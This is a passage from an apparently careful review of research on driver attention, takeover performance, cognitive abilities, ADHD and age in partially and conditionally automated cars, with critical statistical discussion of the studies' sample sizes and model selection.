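The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total and were distracted for about nine of them, almost entirely by activities such as eating and grooming. One driver eating breakfast could account for most of the distracted time.

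IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, based on an earlier analysis of group A, reports that people used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. In the 2024 data, group A's hands-free time with Pilot Assist in the second two weeks totaled less than four minutes. That time could reflect growing complacency in all ten drivers or a habit of one or two.

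### Larger samples and owners' cars

Other studies also found large differences between drivers, but not always a small group of bad drivers. In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018) filmed 16 Tesla owners who used Autopilot daily, in their own cars, for three days. Some mostly kept their hands on the wheel and the rest mostly kept them off, but this was unrelated to whether they watched the road. A steering-wheel sensor like the one in the 14-driver study would therefore have been a poor way to identify the inattentive owners.

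Researchers in Utah lent each of 30 commuters one of five Level 2 cars from model years 2017 to 2019 for six to eight weeks. Individual drivers used the automation for 25 to 99 percent of their highway driving. Among drivers who received warnings, the rate ranged from 0.03 to 1.93 per minute, a roughly sixtyfold difference. Some of that difference must come from the cars, because the Cadillac monitored the driver's eyes while the Tesla, Nissan and Volvo models checked for force on the wheel.

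The results were more reassuring in a much larger study, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018), a Virginia Tech project for NHTSA. Russell, Blanco and colleagues lent 120 people cars from model years 2015 to 2017 for four weeks each. Drivers did something besides driving in about 60 percent of the video clips with both automated steering and speed control on and 66 percent with both off, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unlike the Volvo figures, these include conversations with passengers.

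Drivers had their hands off the wheel in 45 of the 1,295 clips with both features on. The researchers found no extreme abuse, such as attaching an object to the wheel to suppress the warnings. They also reviewed six cases in which a driver ignored a request to steer, and concluded that the drivers were deliberately testing the system. In all six cases, the driver was looking ahead, and in four, the driver's hands were hovering near the wheel.

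This is good evidence about typical behavior but weak evidence about the worst drivers. Each person had only about 11 clips with both features on, and each clip lasted about 15 seconds, for a total of less than three minutes. If a driver abused the system 5 percent of the time, there would be a 57 percent chance that none of 11 random clips would show it.

Researchers can't measure how unevenly inattention is spread among drivers unless they know who was driving, however much data they have. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) uses data from more than 100 cars, but privacy rules prevented the researchers from telling drivers apart. The data therefore can't show whether long glances at the touchscreen came from a few drivers or many.

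### The rare worst driver

One of the 14 drivers, or about 7 percent, had most of the lockouts, but the share of all drivers who would behave the same way could be very different. Even if the 14 were a random sample, that share could be from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 3, at 95 percent confidence. A small study will usually include no drivers of rarer kinds. The table shows how often a random sample would miss them.

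| How common such drivers are | 14 people | 30 people | 120 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 74% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 89% |

The concentration of inattention in a few drivers also makes averages from small samples unreliable. In the invented population where 10 percent of drivers look away 20 percent of the time, a sample of 14 has a 23 percent chance of including none of them, and its average would then be 1 percent. It has a 26 percent chance of including exactly two, which would raise the average to 3.7 percent. Two equally careful studies could therefore report averages that differ almost fourfold because one happened to include two of these drivers and the other included none.

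Real samples are not random, either. People who agree to be filmed for a month in a research institute's car are probably more careful than average, and especially unlikely to drive drunk. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* describes two fatal crashes involving 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. According to Wu (2026), in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*, the driver in one crash was interacting with the infotainment system, while phone use and alcohol contributed to the other. The NTSB's chair cited the 14-driver study when the board discussed these crashes, but a study of sober volunteers can't show how common drunk drivers are.

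Bigger samples are more likely to include rare types of driver. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* describes a project with Virginia Tech that draws on more than 230 drivers of Level 2 cars. A random sample of that size would include at least one driver of a type found in 1 in 100 people about 90 percent of the time. It would still usually miss a type found in 1 in 1,000, although a million cars would have about a thousand such drivers.

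### Are the same people inattentive without automation?

Automation could further distract people who are already distracted when they drive manually, or it could make careful drivers inattentive. The Volvo results give some support to both. Group C was also the most distracted group in manual driving, but only by a few percentage points, and the gap was much larger with Pilot Assist. Three group averages can't show whether the same individuals were the most distracted both in manual driving and with Pilot Assist.

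One driver in group C clearly had a habit of letting go of the wheel even without automated steering. While driving manually or with only cruise control on, this driver repeatedly went more than 20 seconds without holding the wheel at over 55 mph, occasionally steering with a leg. This driver also accounted for 87 percent of the group's hands-free time with cruise control in weeks 3 and 4. That was less than two minutes, however, and a driver steering with a leg may still be watching the road.

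The Utah researchers tested the effect of automation more directly by asking people not to use it on one randomly chosen day a week. Drivers did about as many other things on those days as when using the automation. They did fewer when they chose to drive manually on other days, perhaps because they tended to switch the automation off when the road needed more attention. Comparing automated driving only with manual driving that people have chosen can therefore make automation look more distracting than it is. Phone use rose from week to week whether or not the automation was on. These averages, too, could hide some people who became more distracted with automation and others who became less so.

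Researchers could settle the question by comparing how distracted each person is when driving manually and when using automation, on similar roads. The Volvo study filmed people in both conditions, but 29 drivers are too few for a precise answer.

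## Working memory, attention and other cognitive abilities

When a Level 3 car requests a takeover, two drivers who have both been reading for ten minutes may differ in how quickly they work out what to do. Psychologists have standard tests for abilities that could explain the difference, such as remembering several things at once or switching quickly between tasks. These tests measure what people can do, whereas questionnaires on trust or personality rely on how people describe themselves. If the scores predicted who crashes, an examiner or a carmaker could identify vulnerable drivers before they used the system.

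### What a sudden takeover demands

Drivers need little time to look up and touch the wheel. In *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015), 89 people typed texts or searched the internet on a simulated car's central screen while the car followed an SUV along a highway. After two easy takeovers, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle at the last moment. A convoy blocked the next lane, so the drivers had to brake. Those who weren't already watching the road looked up an average of 0.69 seconds after the takeover request, and drivers touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds.

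The researchers had sorted the drivers into three groups by where they looked in the minute before the request. In the least watchful group, the longest look away from the road averaged 44 seconds, compared with 9 seconds in the most watchful. The groups did not differ significantly in how soon they looked up or touched the wheel. But the least watchful drivers braked after 2.31 seconds and the most watchful after 1.63, and 45 percent of the first group crashed, compared with 15 percent of the second. Most of the delay therefore came after the hands had reached the wheel, while drivers were still working out what was happening. (They operated the screen with a knob, so they had nothing to put down first.)

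*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022), a standard simulator course with 12 takeovers, divides taking back control into perception, awareness, decision and action. Before any of these, the driver has to leave the other task, and looking up may not be enough. *Will drivers cognitively disengage from previous tasks following scheduled takeovers?* (2026) examines "attention residue", in which the driver's mind stays on the earlier task after the takeover. Motivation, a tendency to let the mind wander while driving, and the difficulty of the driving predicted how much residue people reported.

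Each demand has a plausible matching ability, and each ability has at least one test.

| Demand | Ability | Test | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the other task | Task switching | Task-switching test | Judges a digit's size or whether it is odd or even, as the rule keeps changing |
| Rebuilding a picture of traffic | Working memory for places | Corsi | Repeats a growing sequence of squares that light up on a grid |
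| Keeping that picture up to date | Working memory for recent items | N-back | Responds when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier |
| Ignoring what doesn't matter | Resisting distraction | Flanker | Reports which way the middle arrow points when its neighbors may point the other way |
| Choosing a maneuver and dropping a bad one | Stopping an action | Stop-signal | Presses a key for each arrow, unless the arrow turns red |
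| Steering | Hand-eye coordination | Tracking | Keeps a mouse cursor on a moving ball |

These matches are hypotheses. Remembering squares on a grid is somewhat like remembering where the other cars are, but the squares don't move and pose no danger. Most tests also draw on several abilities, so a person can do badly at the N-back because they press buttons slowly or slept poorly.

### One emergency for 113 drivers

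In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to link such tests to crashes. They gave nine tests to 118 people aged 20 to 60. They used all the tests in the table except the task-switching one, which they replaced with a pencil-and-paper test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order. The other tests measured planning, keeping track of several moving balls, and steering one ball clear of the rest. Together with age, years since passing the driving test and distance driven per year, the tests gave 15 measures for each person.

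After a practice drive, each person faced a single critical takeover. The simulated Level 3 car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane while the driver read scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead moved left to reveal a stationary one, and the car requested a takeover with eight seconds left to avoid it. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first would enter the blind spot three seconds after the request. Drivers therefore had about five seconds from when the text stopped to see that car and judge its speed. They could merge between the two cars, slow down and merge behind both, or stop.

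The researchers excluded five people because of technical problems or improper takeovers, such as losing control or not responding, so the analysis may leave out some of the worst performances. Of the remaining 113 drivers, 63 avoided a collision. Forty-one stopped or slowed a great deal and merged behind both cars, and 22 merged between them. The other 50 collided, mostly with the first of the fast cars.

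Schnebelen and colleagues then used a statistical model to predict from the test scores which drivers would avoid a collision. The version they selected uses five of the 15 measures.

| Measure | Improvement of one standard deviation | Change in the odds of avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory (Corsi) | 2 more squares | +56% |
| Tracking a ball | On the ball for 8.9 more percentage points of the time | +42% |
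| Annual mileage | 17,584 km more | +24% |
| Stopping an action (stop-signal) | 39 milliseconds faster | −34% |
| Resisting distraction (Flanker) | 2.8 more percentage points correct | −30% |

The paper describes these as changes in the probability of success, but this kind of model gives changes in the odds, which sound larger. If a driver has a 56 percent chance of success, raising the odds by 56 percent increases that chance to about 66 percent.

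Working memory could help because a driver has to keep the two fast cars in mind while looking ahead at the obstacle. After the drive, participants marked on a diagram which vehicles they had noticed at the moment of the request and how fast each was going. Those who had avoided a collision were more accurate. This fits the explanation, but crashing may also have affected what the other participants remembered.

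The model does not include some abilities that seem at least as relevant, such as planning, task switching and keeping track of several moving objects, nor does it include age or years of driving. The absence of task switching is easy to explain, because the text had stopped two seconds before the request, which gave drivers time to switch. A rival model that included the moving-objects test made only three more errors, so the test's absence is weak evidence that the ability is unimportant.

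### How well the model predicts

| | Model predicted success | Model predicted a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided a collision | 50 | 13 |
| Collided | 20 | 30 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome for 80 of the 113 drivers, or 70.8 percent. Schnebelen and colleagues describe this as about 20 points better than chance, taking chance as 50 percent. Because most drivers succeeded, predicting success for everyone would have been right 55.8 percent of the time. The tests improved on that by 15 points, or 17 drivers, but the model failed to identify 20 of the 50 drivers who collided.

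Even this improvement is probably overstated. The researchers tried all 32,767 possible sets of the 15 measures, comparing how well each set predicted each driver's outcome from data on the other 112. The model with all 15 measures made 45 errors (60 percent accuracy), only five fewer than predicting success for everyone would have made. The best set, which had five measures, made 33. Dropping useless measures can improve a model's predictions, but the best of thousands of models can also score well partly by chance.

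If all 32,767 models had guessed by tossing coins, independently of one another, the best would be expected to classify about 70 percent of the drivers correctly. The real models were far from independent because they all drew on the same 15 measures, so luck would have produced a lower best score, though the published analysis can't show how much lower.

Schnebelen and colleagues checked their result against chance by shuffling the scores on the five chosen measures 10,000 times. The model never did as well with shuffled scores as with the real ones, so the five measures fit these drivers better than random numbers would. But the researchers had chosen the measures because they fit these drivers well, and the check didn't repeat the search that found them. A stricter check would shuffle which drivers had collided and search all 32,767 sets of measures again after each shuffle. Testing the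 same five measures on new drivers would be better still.

The individual tests give little support. Only two of the 15 measures, the Corsi test (p = 0.03) and the stop-signal test (p = 0.04), differed significantly between drivers who collided and those who didn't. Neither difference remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If the measures were independent and none had a real effect, there would be a 17 percent chance of at least two significant differences. The Corsi gap was about 0.43 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen driver who avoided a collision would outscore a randomly chosen driver who collided about 62 percent of the time. A real effect of that size is quite believable, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

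### Self-control and collisions

People who were better at resisting distraction and stopping an action were more likely to crash. This is the most surprising result, because both abilities ought to help a driver who has started to swerve left and then sees a car there.

Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these people were too good at keeping distractions from interrupting their reading. To concentrate on moving text with a moving road in view, a person has to ignore the road. People who are good at this may take longer to return their attention to the road, and may keep looking at the screen after the text has stopped, as some drivers did in the earlier study from which the researchers took the scenario. They may also ignore the mirrors as a distraction. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by recording where drivers look.

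Several features of the study cast doubt on this result. The Flanker test had 80 trials, so a difference of 2.8 percentage points is about two wrong key presses. That score also counts the easy trials, in which all the arrows point the same way. The final model leaves out a more direct measure of distraction, which is how much a person slows down when the arrows disagree. In the stop-signal test, each person had only about 16 chances to stop. Noise alone wouldn't reverse the direction of a link, but this unexpected link between noisy scores and collisions was found by searching thousands of models. It needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design cars.

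### What this would mean for screening drivers

Suppose a licensing office used the model anyway. Real takeovers should go wrong much less often than those in the experiment, because the scenario was deliberately hard: 59 percent of drivers had collided in the earlier study. If 5 percent of drivers failed and the model's error rates matched those in the experiment, the results for 1,000 drivers would be as follows.

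| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail the takeover | 30 | 20 |
| Would manage it | 196 | 754 |

Of the 226 drivers the model flagged, 30 would fail, or about 13 percent. An office that barred everyone flagged would turn away 196 people who would have coped and let through 20 who would fail. If only 1 percent of all drivers failed, about 3 percent of those flagged would fail.

Accuracy is misleading here. In this population the model would be right about 78 percent of drivers, while predicting success for everyone would be right about 95 percent but identify none of those who would fail. Still, a flagged driver would be about five times as likely to fail as one who wasn't flagged. That might justify modest measures, such as extra practice or an earlier takeover request, but it wouldn't justify a ban. All these figures assume that the model works as well on new drivers as on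 the 113 used to build it, which is unlikely.

Information from inside the car may predict takeovers better than a test taken beforehand. Kim and Jo (2026), in *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, used data from 46 drivers to predict which takeovers would last longer than four seconds, the point at which a United Nations regulation requires the car to escalate its request. Their model was right 77 percent of the time. Its main predictors included what the driver was doing, how much they had been looking at the road, and their age. An earlier model that they describe sorted 90 people's takeovers into good and slow with 64 percent accuracy, using only demographic information and how often the person had repeated the experiment. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each depends on how common slow takeovers were, but a licensing office can't test in advance for some of the first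 model's predictors, such as what the driver is doing when the request comes.

### With and without a second task

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, asked whether the abilities that matter depend on the circumstances. They tested 35 drivers aged under 35 and 35 aged over 65. A car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stopped truck, and participants had four seconds to take over and move into a lane with other traffic. Each participant did this once after riding with no other task and once after a listening task, in which they heard a letter every two seconds and pressed a button when it was the target.

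Without the listening task, people who were more accurate on the N-back test steered more steadily (a correlation of 0.26). With the listening task, people who lost less time when switching between tasks steered more steadily (0.29). A plausible explanation is that drivers with nothing else to do mainly have to update their picture of the traffic, while drivers with another task must first switch away from that task.

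The evidence for this is weak. The correlation for task switching was 0.22 without the listening task and 0.29 with it. These values are close, although one was statistically significant and the other just missed the threshold. Peng and colleagues also tested 20 correlations, between five combinations of test scores and two measures of driving in both conditions. Two were significant, and chance alone would produce one on average.

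Age may also explain part of the correlation between memory and steering, because the older drivers did worse on the memory test and steered less steadily, and the correlations pool both age groups. Based on the published group differences, age alone would produce a correlation of about 0.19 between accuracy on the harder version of the N-back and steady steering, even if memory made no difference among people of the same age. Steadier steering also wasn't necessarily safer, since everyone had to change lanes. None of the abilities predicted the time to collision when drivers pulled out.

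Peng and colleagues found no link between inhibition and driving. This is weak evidence against the idea that poor inhibition causes crashes, because their inhibition test was so easy that both age groups got about 95 percent or more right. The drivers were also given a listening task, which didn't require them to ignore the sight of the road.

Both experiments suggest that working memory matters, and Schnebelen and colleagues cite this agreement in support of their result. But they gave their drivers an N-back test as well as the Corsi test, and neither N-back score was included in the final model. Peng and colleagues didn't use the Corsi test. The agreement between the studies is therefore more about the name of the ability than about any particular measure of it.

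### Doing two things at once

A driver who watches the road while using a phone is doing two tasks, so a test of multitasking might predict takeovers better than a test of memory. *Prediction of take-over time in highly automated driving by two psychometric tests* (Körber, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2015) used a three-minute multitasking test with two screens. People watched for a red dot on one screen and searched for an X among other letters on the other. Their score was the combined reaction time. A separate test measured simple reaction time by having people press a single key whenever an X appeared.

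The 23 drivers with usable data then spent about 38 minutes in a simulated automated car, solving visual puzzles for 10 cents each. They lost half the money if they hit something. Five times, the vehicles ahead moved aside to reveal a crash or a breakdown. The obstacle became visible ten seconds before impact, but the car gave its signal only three seconds before. The researchers had told the drivers that they were still responsible for safety, and some looked up early enough to act before the signal. Takeover time here therefore partly measures monitoring, which makes the result more relevant to Level 2 than most.

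In the first two emergencies, drivers who were slower on the multitasking test took over later. A driver one standard deviation slower took over about 0.66 seconds later in the first and 0.83 seconds later in the second, which is a large delay when the signal comes three seconds before impact. The slower drivers had also looked more at the puzzles and less at the road, so they may have been late because they hadn't seen the obstacle, regardless of how quickly they reacted once they saw it.

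Simple reaction time did not predict takeover time. This is not very surprising, because even a driver with fast reflexes will take over late if they are looking at a puzzle, and these drivers' reaction times typically differed by only about 30 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for their takeover times.

From the third emergency onward, multitasking ability no longer significantly predicted takeover time. Practice may have helped the weaker multitaskers catch up, as Körber and colleagues suggest, but the sample is too small to show that the link faded. The standardized effect fell from 0.61 in the second emergency to 0.31 in the third, but with 23 people, a measured correlation of 0.31 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The researchers also report that the worst quarter of multitaskers stayed slower throughout, which they take as evidence of a stable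 difference between people. However, that quarter was about six drivers, and the overall difference between quarters was not significant (p = 0.09).

If the link does fade with practice, the early emergencies matter most. Owners of Level 3 cars will probably face few critical takeovers, perhaps years apart, so they won't be able to learn from five in one afternoon. Schnebelen and colleagues therefore gave each driver only one critical takeover.

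Drivers' looking habits are fairly consistent over a short time. Zeeb and colleagues classified their drivers at several points in the same drive. The classifications at minutes 11 and 19 correlated at 0.50, and those at minutes 19 and 26 at 0.70. The groups did not differ significantly in age, annual mileage or experience with driver assistance. Multitasking ability may partly explain the differences between the groups, but Zeeb and colleagues didn't test it, and 15 minutes is much too short to show that these habits are a stable trait.

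### Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder

People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have lasting difficulties with attention, restlessness or impulsive behavior. Watching a Level 2 car drive itself seems especially hard for them.

Parker, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of level 2 automation and ADHD symptomatology on young drivers' attention*, tested this prediction in a simulator, using a map task on a tablet as a distraction. Young drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time under partial automation than when driving manually. Those with many ADHD symptoms did not differ significantly from those with few, and automation did not affect them significantly more.

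In a related experiment (*Impact of L2 automated systems on hazard anticipation and mitigation behavior*), Ebadi, Helm and colleagues (2021) had 68 young drivers with and without ADHD drive through three scenarios twice, once manually and once with a Level 2 system. Automation made both groups worse at anticipating hazards. It also made them worse on two measures of how they dealt with hazards, but better on a third. Automation affected the two groups' skills differently, but the pattern was too mixed to say that it harms drivers with ADHD more in general.

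Both experiments grouped people by ADHD symptoms, and many people with a good number of symptoms have no diagnosis. A larger simulator project with 156 participants compared drivers with and without a diagnosis. Those with ADHD steered less steadily and braked harder when they took over in rain after a secondary task. The difference may appear mainly when drivers face several demands at once, which would explain why a simpler test misses it. But the project compared the groups across several combinations of weather and secondary task, so a difference in one combination could be due to chance.

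Safe Home Alabama's *Teen Driving Performance Associated with Distraction, ADHD, and Other Risk Factors* summarizes an analysis of teenagers filmed while driving ordinary cars. Those with ADHD looked away from the road more often, but the crash risk associated with looking away was not measurably different for them than for other teenagers. Crashes are rare, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

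Failure to find a difference in a simulator is also weak evidence. An experiment with 34 drivers in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Drivers with ADHD could therefore be somewhat worse at supervising a Level 2 car, and the two symptom studies might not detect it. The studies do show that automation also impairs attention in young drivers with few symptoms, so a rule aimed only at people with ADHD would miss most of the young drivers affected.

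## Older and younger drivers

In several experiments, drivers in their sixties and seventies took back control about as quickly as much younger drivers, even though reaction speed, working memory and the ability to switch between tasks all tend to decline in later life.

### How age could hurt or help

Aging could slow every step of a takeover. *Driving Behavior of Older and Younger Drivers in Simplified Emergency Scenarios* (2025) cites research showing that strength and mobility decline with age, and that older drivers take longer to perceive a signal, judge what it means and act on it. Clark adds in *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation* (2016) that older people find visual search and switching attention harder, and that their reaction times vary more from one attempt to the next. A driver who needs glasses to read a tablet may also have to take them off before they can see the road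 clearly.

Older drivers also have advantages. Many know their limits and avoid driving at night, in heavy traffic or in bad weather. They have usually driven for decades, and they may be less tempted by a phone. Drivers who are already watching the road when the alert sounds can respond sooner, which could make up for slow reactions. In Zeeb and colleagues' experiment, the most watchful drivers braked about 0.7 seconds sooner than the least watchful.

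If both accounts are right, older drivers should do fairly well under partial automation, where their job is to watch the road and the system. They should do worse under conditional automation if they are absorbed in something else when the request to take back control comes.

### A few seconds' notice

*Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving on driver's takeover* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2019) reviews four earlier simulator experiments that gave drivers 4.5 to 7.5 seconds' notice to take over. None found a significant effect of age on takeover time.

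Körber and colleagues (2016) distracted drivers with a question-and-answer game on a hands-free phone and varied the amount of traffic. Older drivers took over about as quickly as younger ones, but they braked more often and kept a longer time to collision. Miller and colleagues (2016) had people watch a movie, read a story on a tablet or monitor the car, and found no significant effect of age on takeover performance. Molnar (2017) gave drivers nothing else to do, and people aged 65 to 75 behaved much like those aged 25 to 45.

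Despite these results, age could still make a difference when a driver is absorbed in another task. A hands-free phone game leaves the eyes free to watch the road, and Li and colleagues point out that people could stop Körber's and Miller's tasks whenever they liked.

The fourth experiment, from Clark's thesis and published by Clark and Feng in 2017, is the most informative about what people choose to do. Each driver took over 12 times before construction zones, with either 4.5 or 7.5 seconds' notice, and could do anything they liked during about 20 minutes of automated driving. The figures in this table are averages per driver.

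| | Younger drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drivers | 17 | 18 |
| Average age | 20 | 70 |
| Times they used an electronic device | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Times they talked to the experimenter | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Total time on other activities | 5 min 40 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Response time with 4.5 seconds' notice | 2.05 s | 2.09 s |
| Response time with 7.5 seconds' notice | 2.32 s | 1.50 s |
| Speed just after taking over | 65 km/h | 51 km/h |

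The younger drivers mostly used their phones, while the older ones chatted. In Clark's figures, the younger drivers spent almost twice as long on other activities on average, although Li and colleagues describe the older drivers in this experiment as more likely to become heavily engaged in them. Times varied a lot within each group, though. The more active half of the older drivers spent over five minutes on other activities, more than three times as long as the less active half of the younger ones.

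Clark measured response time from the alert until the driver's hands returned to the wheel or feet to the pedals, which happens before the first deliberate input. Across both notice periods, the older drivers were 0.38 seconds faster than the younger drivers, but given the sample size, they could truly be anywhere from about a second faster to 0.2 seconds slower. The analysis also left out two older drivers who kept their hands and feet in place throughout or always moved before the alert. They were probably the readiest, so leaving them out probably makes the older group look slower than it was.

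Clark concluded that older drivers benefited more than younger drivers from the longer notice. This is hard to explain, because the alert was the same two beeps for both notice periods, and the car kept driving until the notice ran out. In the first second or two, drivers could have told the notice periods apart only by how far away the construction zone looked. Most of the benefit came from the older drivers who were most engaged in other activities, a group of nine at most, so the result may be due to chance.

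The older drivers slowed down more than the younger drivers and wandered slightly less in their lane, which is sensible when approaching a construction zone. But they also braked much harder, which could cause a rear-end collision in traffic. Their takeovers would therefore rate as better than the younger drivers' if quality were measured by lane-keeping, but worse if it were measured by braking.

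### Twenty seconds' notice

Li and colleagues gave drivers far more time, asking them to take over 20 seconds before the car would reach a stationary one. They tested 37 people aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81 in a simulated car that drove itself for a minute before the request. Each person did one run while watching the road and one while reading aloud from a tablet mounted well to one side. Half of the drivers were on a city road at 30 mph and the rest were on a motorway at 60 mph.

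| Average, in seconds | Younger, watching | Older, watching | Younger, reading | Older, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, hands and feet in position | 1.30 | 1.37 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| First deliberate steering or pedal input | 2.60 | 2.35 | 3.10 | 4.47 |
| Turn signal on | 6.58 | 6.56 | 7.41 | 10.09 |
| Time to collision on clearing the stationary car | 10.5 | 12.0 | 10.1 | 8.7 |

Among drivers who had been watching the road, the older ones were about as fast as the younger ones and left slightly more room. Reading delayed the first input by half a second in younger drivers and by more than two seconds in older ones. Most of the effect of age therefore came from older drivers taking longer to leave another task and work out what was happening. Slower movement can't explain it, because drivers who had been watching the road also had to move their hands and feet back to the controls.

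Even among drivers who were reading, the age groups overlapped. Judging by the published spreads, a randomly chosen older reader would take over later than a randomly chosen younger one about three times in four.

The slower takeovers had little effect on safety in this experiment. Nobody crashed, and the only near miss involved an older driver who had been reading and cleared the other car with 1.4 seconds to spare. But older drivers turned the wheel more widely and put their own car through stronger acceleration, whether or not they had been reading. Extra time seems to have made up for their slower decisions but not for their rougher handling of the controls.

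Li and colleagues suggest that they found an effect of age on takeover time because 20 seconds' notice made the task easy. They cite research in which older people were slower than younger people on simple reaction tasks but just as accurate, while on complex tasks they were just as fast but made more mistakes. If this explanation is right, age should affect takeover time when drivers have plenty of notice and takeover quality when they have little. The four earlier experiments fit this prediction for time but not for quality, since the older drivers in Körber's study kept a longer time to collision despite the short notice.

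The reading task is a simpler explanation than urgency. A person reading aloud from a screen off to one side can't keep an eye on the road, whereas drivers in most of the earlier experiments could. Carmakers should give older drivers more notice if urgency matters most, but if the task matters most, it may be enough to put the reading material where they can see the road behind it.

The absence of collisions is also only limited reassurance, because there was no other traffic and drivers could change lanes whenever they were ready. Older drivers who had been reading took ten seconds to put on the turn signal, which was half of the notice they were given. People act sooner when they have less time, but it isn't clear that these drivers could have signaled within three or four seconds. To give 20 seconds' notice at 60 mph, the car would also have to detect a stationary vehicle 536 meters away,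 which Li and colleagues accept would often be impossible without sensors on the road or in other vehicles.

### Forty minutes of partial automation

In *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), 42 older drivers (average age 65.5) and 40 younger drivers (average age 37) used a simulated Level 2 system. One minute of automation is too short for anyone to get bored, but in this study hazards appeared after about 7 minutes and again after about 38. In each age group, some drivers had to monitor the road and the rest were free to do other things.

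The older drivers looked less at other tasks than the younger drivers did, and they were less drowsy, both by their own ratings and by how much of the time their eyes were closed. They still took over later, with stronger acceleration and more wandering in the lane. When the older drivers did other tasks, their drowsiness did not change significantly, but they took over less well and crashed more often.

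This is the strongest evidence against the idea that caution makes up for aging, because the older drivers were slower even in the kind of driving that should suit them. It also conflicts with Li and colleagues' result for drivers watching the road. One possible reason is the older drivers' eye movements. They fixed on each point for longer and made smaller jumps between points, so they may have covered less of the scene while looking at the road just as much.

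Pan, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, reviewed 29 experiments and found the same combination. Younger drivers were more prone to drowsiness, but older drivers took longer to start steering and crashed more often. Drowsiness builds up with time, so a comparison made in the first ten minutes may be unfair to older drivers. On a two-hour motorway trip, sleepiness could impair a 25-year-old's takeover performance more than age impairs a 65-year-old's, but the 2024 experiment lasted only about 40 minutes, which is too short to test this.

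### Older drivers on real roads

In *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, Antin, Klauer and colleagues compared older and younger drivers' first three hours of using Level 2 systems on public roads. The 14 older drivers, aged 70 to 79, borrowed cars for six weeks. The 82 younger drivers, aged 25 to 54, came from the Virginia Tech study for NHTSA and borrowed a similar set of cars for four weeks.

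The older drivers looked away from the road less often and for shorter periods than the younger drivers, and their longest glances away were shorter. With the automation on, they were also less likely to be doing something besides driving. But both groups did the riskiest activities equally often, so the difference was in the less risky ones.

The older drivers used the systems much less than the middle-aged drivers did. They switched them on an average of nine times each, and none of them reached more than three hours of use in six weeks. The middle-aged drivers averaged 28 activations within their first three hours. This difference may have more to do with where people lived than with their age. The middle-aged drivers commuted around Washington, D.C., while the older ones lived in and around a small town in Virginia, where there is less motorway traffic.

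The older drivers' light use of the automation limits what these results can show. Among the Volvo drivers whom Reagan and colleagues filmed, two of the three groups became much more distracted only in the second half of the month. The older drivers may not have used the automation enough for that change to appear. If so, their shorter glances may reflect unfamiliarity as much as caution, and with daily use they might come to behave like younger drivers.

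Older drivers, like the middle-aged group, exceeded the speed limit more often with the automation on than when it was available but off. Across both groups, speeds were 4.4 mph higher with it on. Antin and colleagues suggest that drivers may feel protected, but also note that people tend to switch the systems on where traffic is flowing freely.

Drivers can also look at the road without noticing what is on it. Earlier research on intersections found that older drivers scan less widely and can miss hazards that come from the side. Antin and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because they counted glances at mirrors and side windows as attention to the road. But a camera that checks only whether a driver's eyes are on the road will rate an older driver who stares straight ahead as highly attentive.

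VTTI's *Examining senior drivers adaptation to mixed level automated vehicles* compares how the same older drivers handled the cars with how people of similar age handled cars without driver assistance. Adaptive cruise control may have helped the first group keep a smoother speed, but they kept their position in the lane less well on trips when they used it. Rudin-Brown and Parker found something similar on their test track, so age is probably not the cause.

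### Trust and willingness to do other things

Older people don't seem to distrust driver assistance in general. In weekly phone surveys, the drivers who borrowed cars in Virginia reported high trust at the start, and it hardly changed. According to *Examining Senior Drivers Adaptation to Mixed Level Automated Vehicles*, they preferred features that gave them information, such as blind-spot alerts, to ones that took control, such as lane keeping. Their confidence rose as they used the systems more.

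*In ADAS we trust* (Attuquayefio, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,330 Australian drivers aged 60 to 98. Most found driver assistance useful and easy to use, but they were divided over whether it was trustworthy and reliable, and they were generally uncomfortable with self-driving cars. Most had learned about the features from the manual or the dealer, whereas many of the Tesla enthusiasts described experimenting on public roads. Learning from a manual or dealer may give drivers a more cautious idea of what the system is for.

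The survey has no younger group for comparison. The researchers recruited the respondents online through a seniors' organization, and three-quarters of them were men, so the group was probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. The features in the survey ranged from ordinary cruise control to automatic emergency braking, and a driver can trust all of those without trusting a car to steer.

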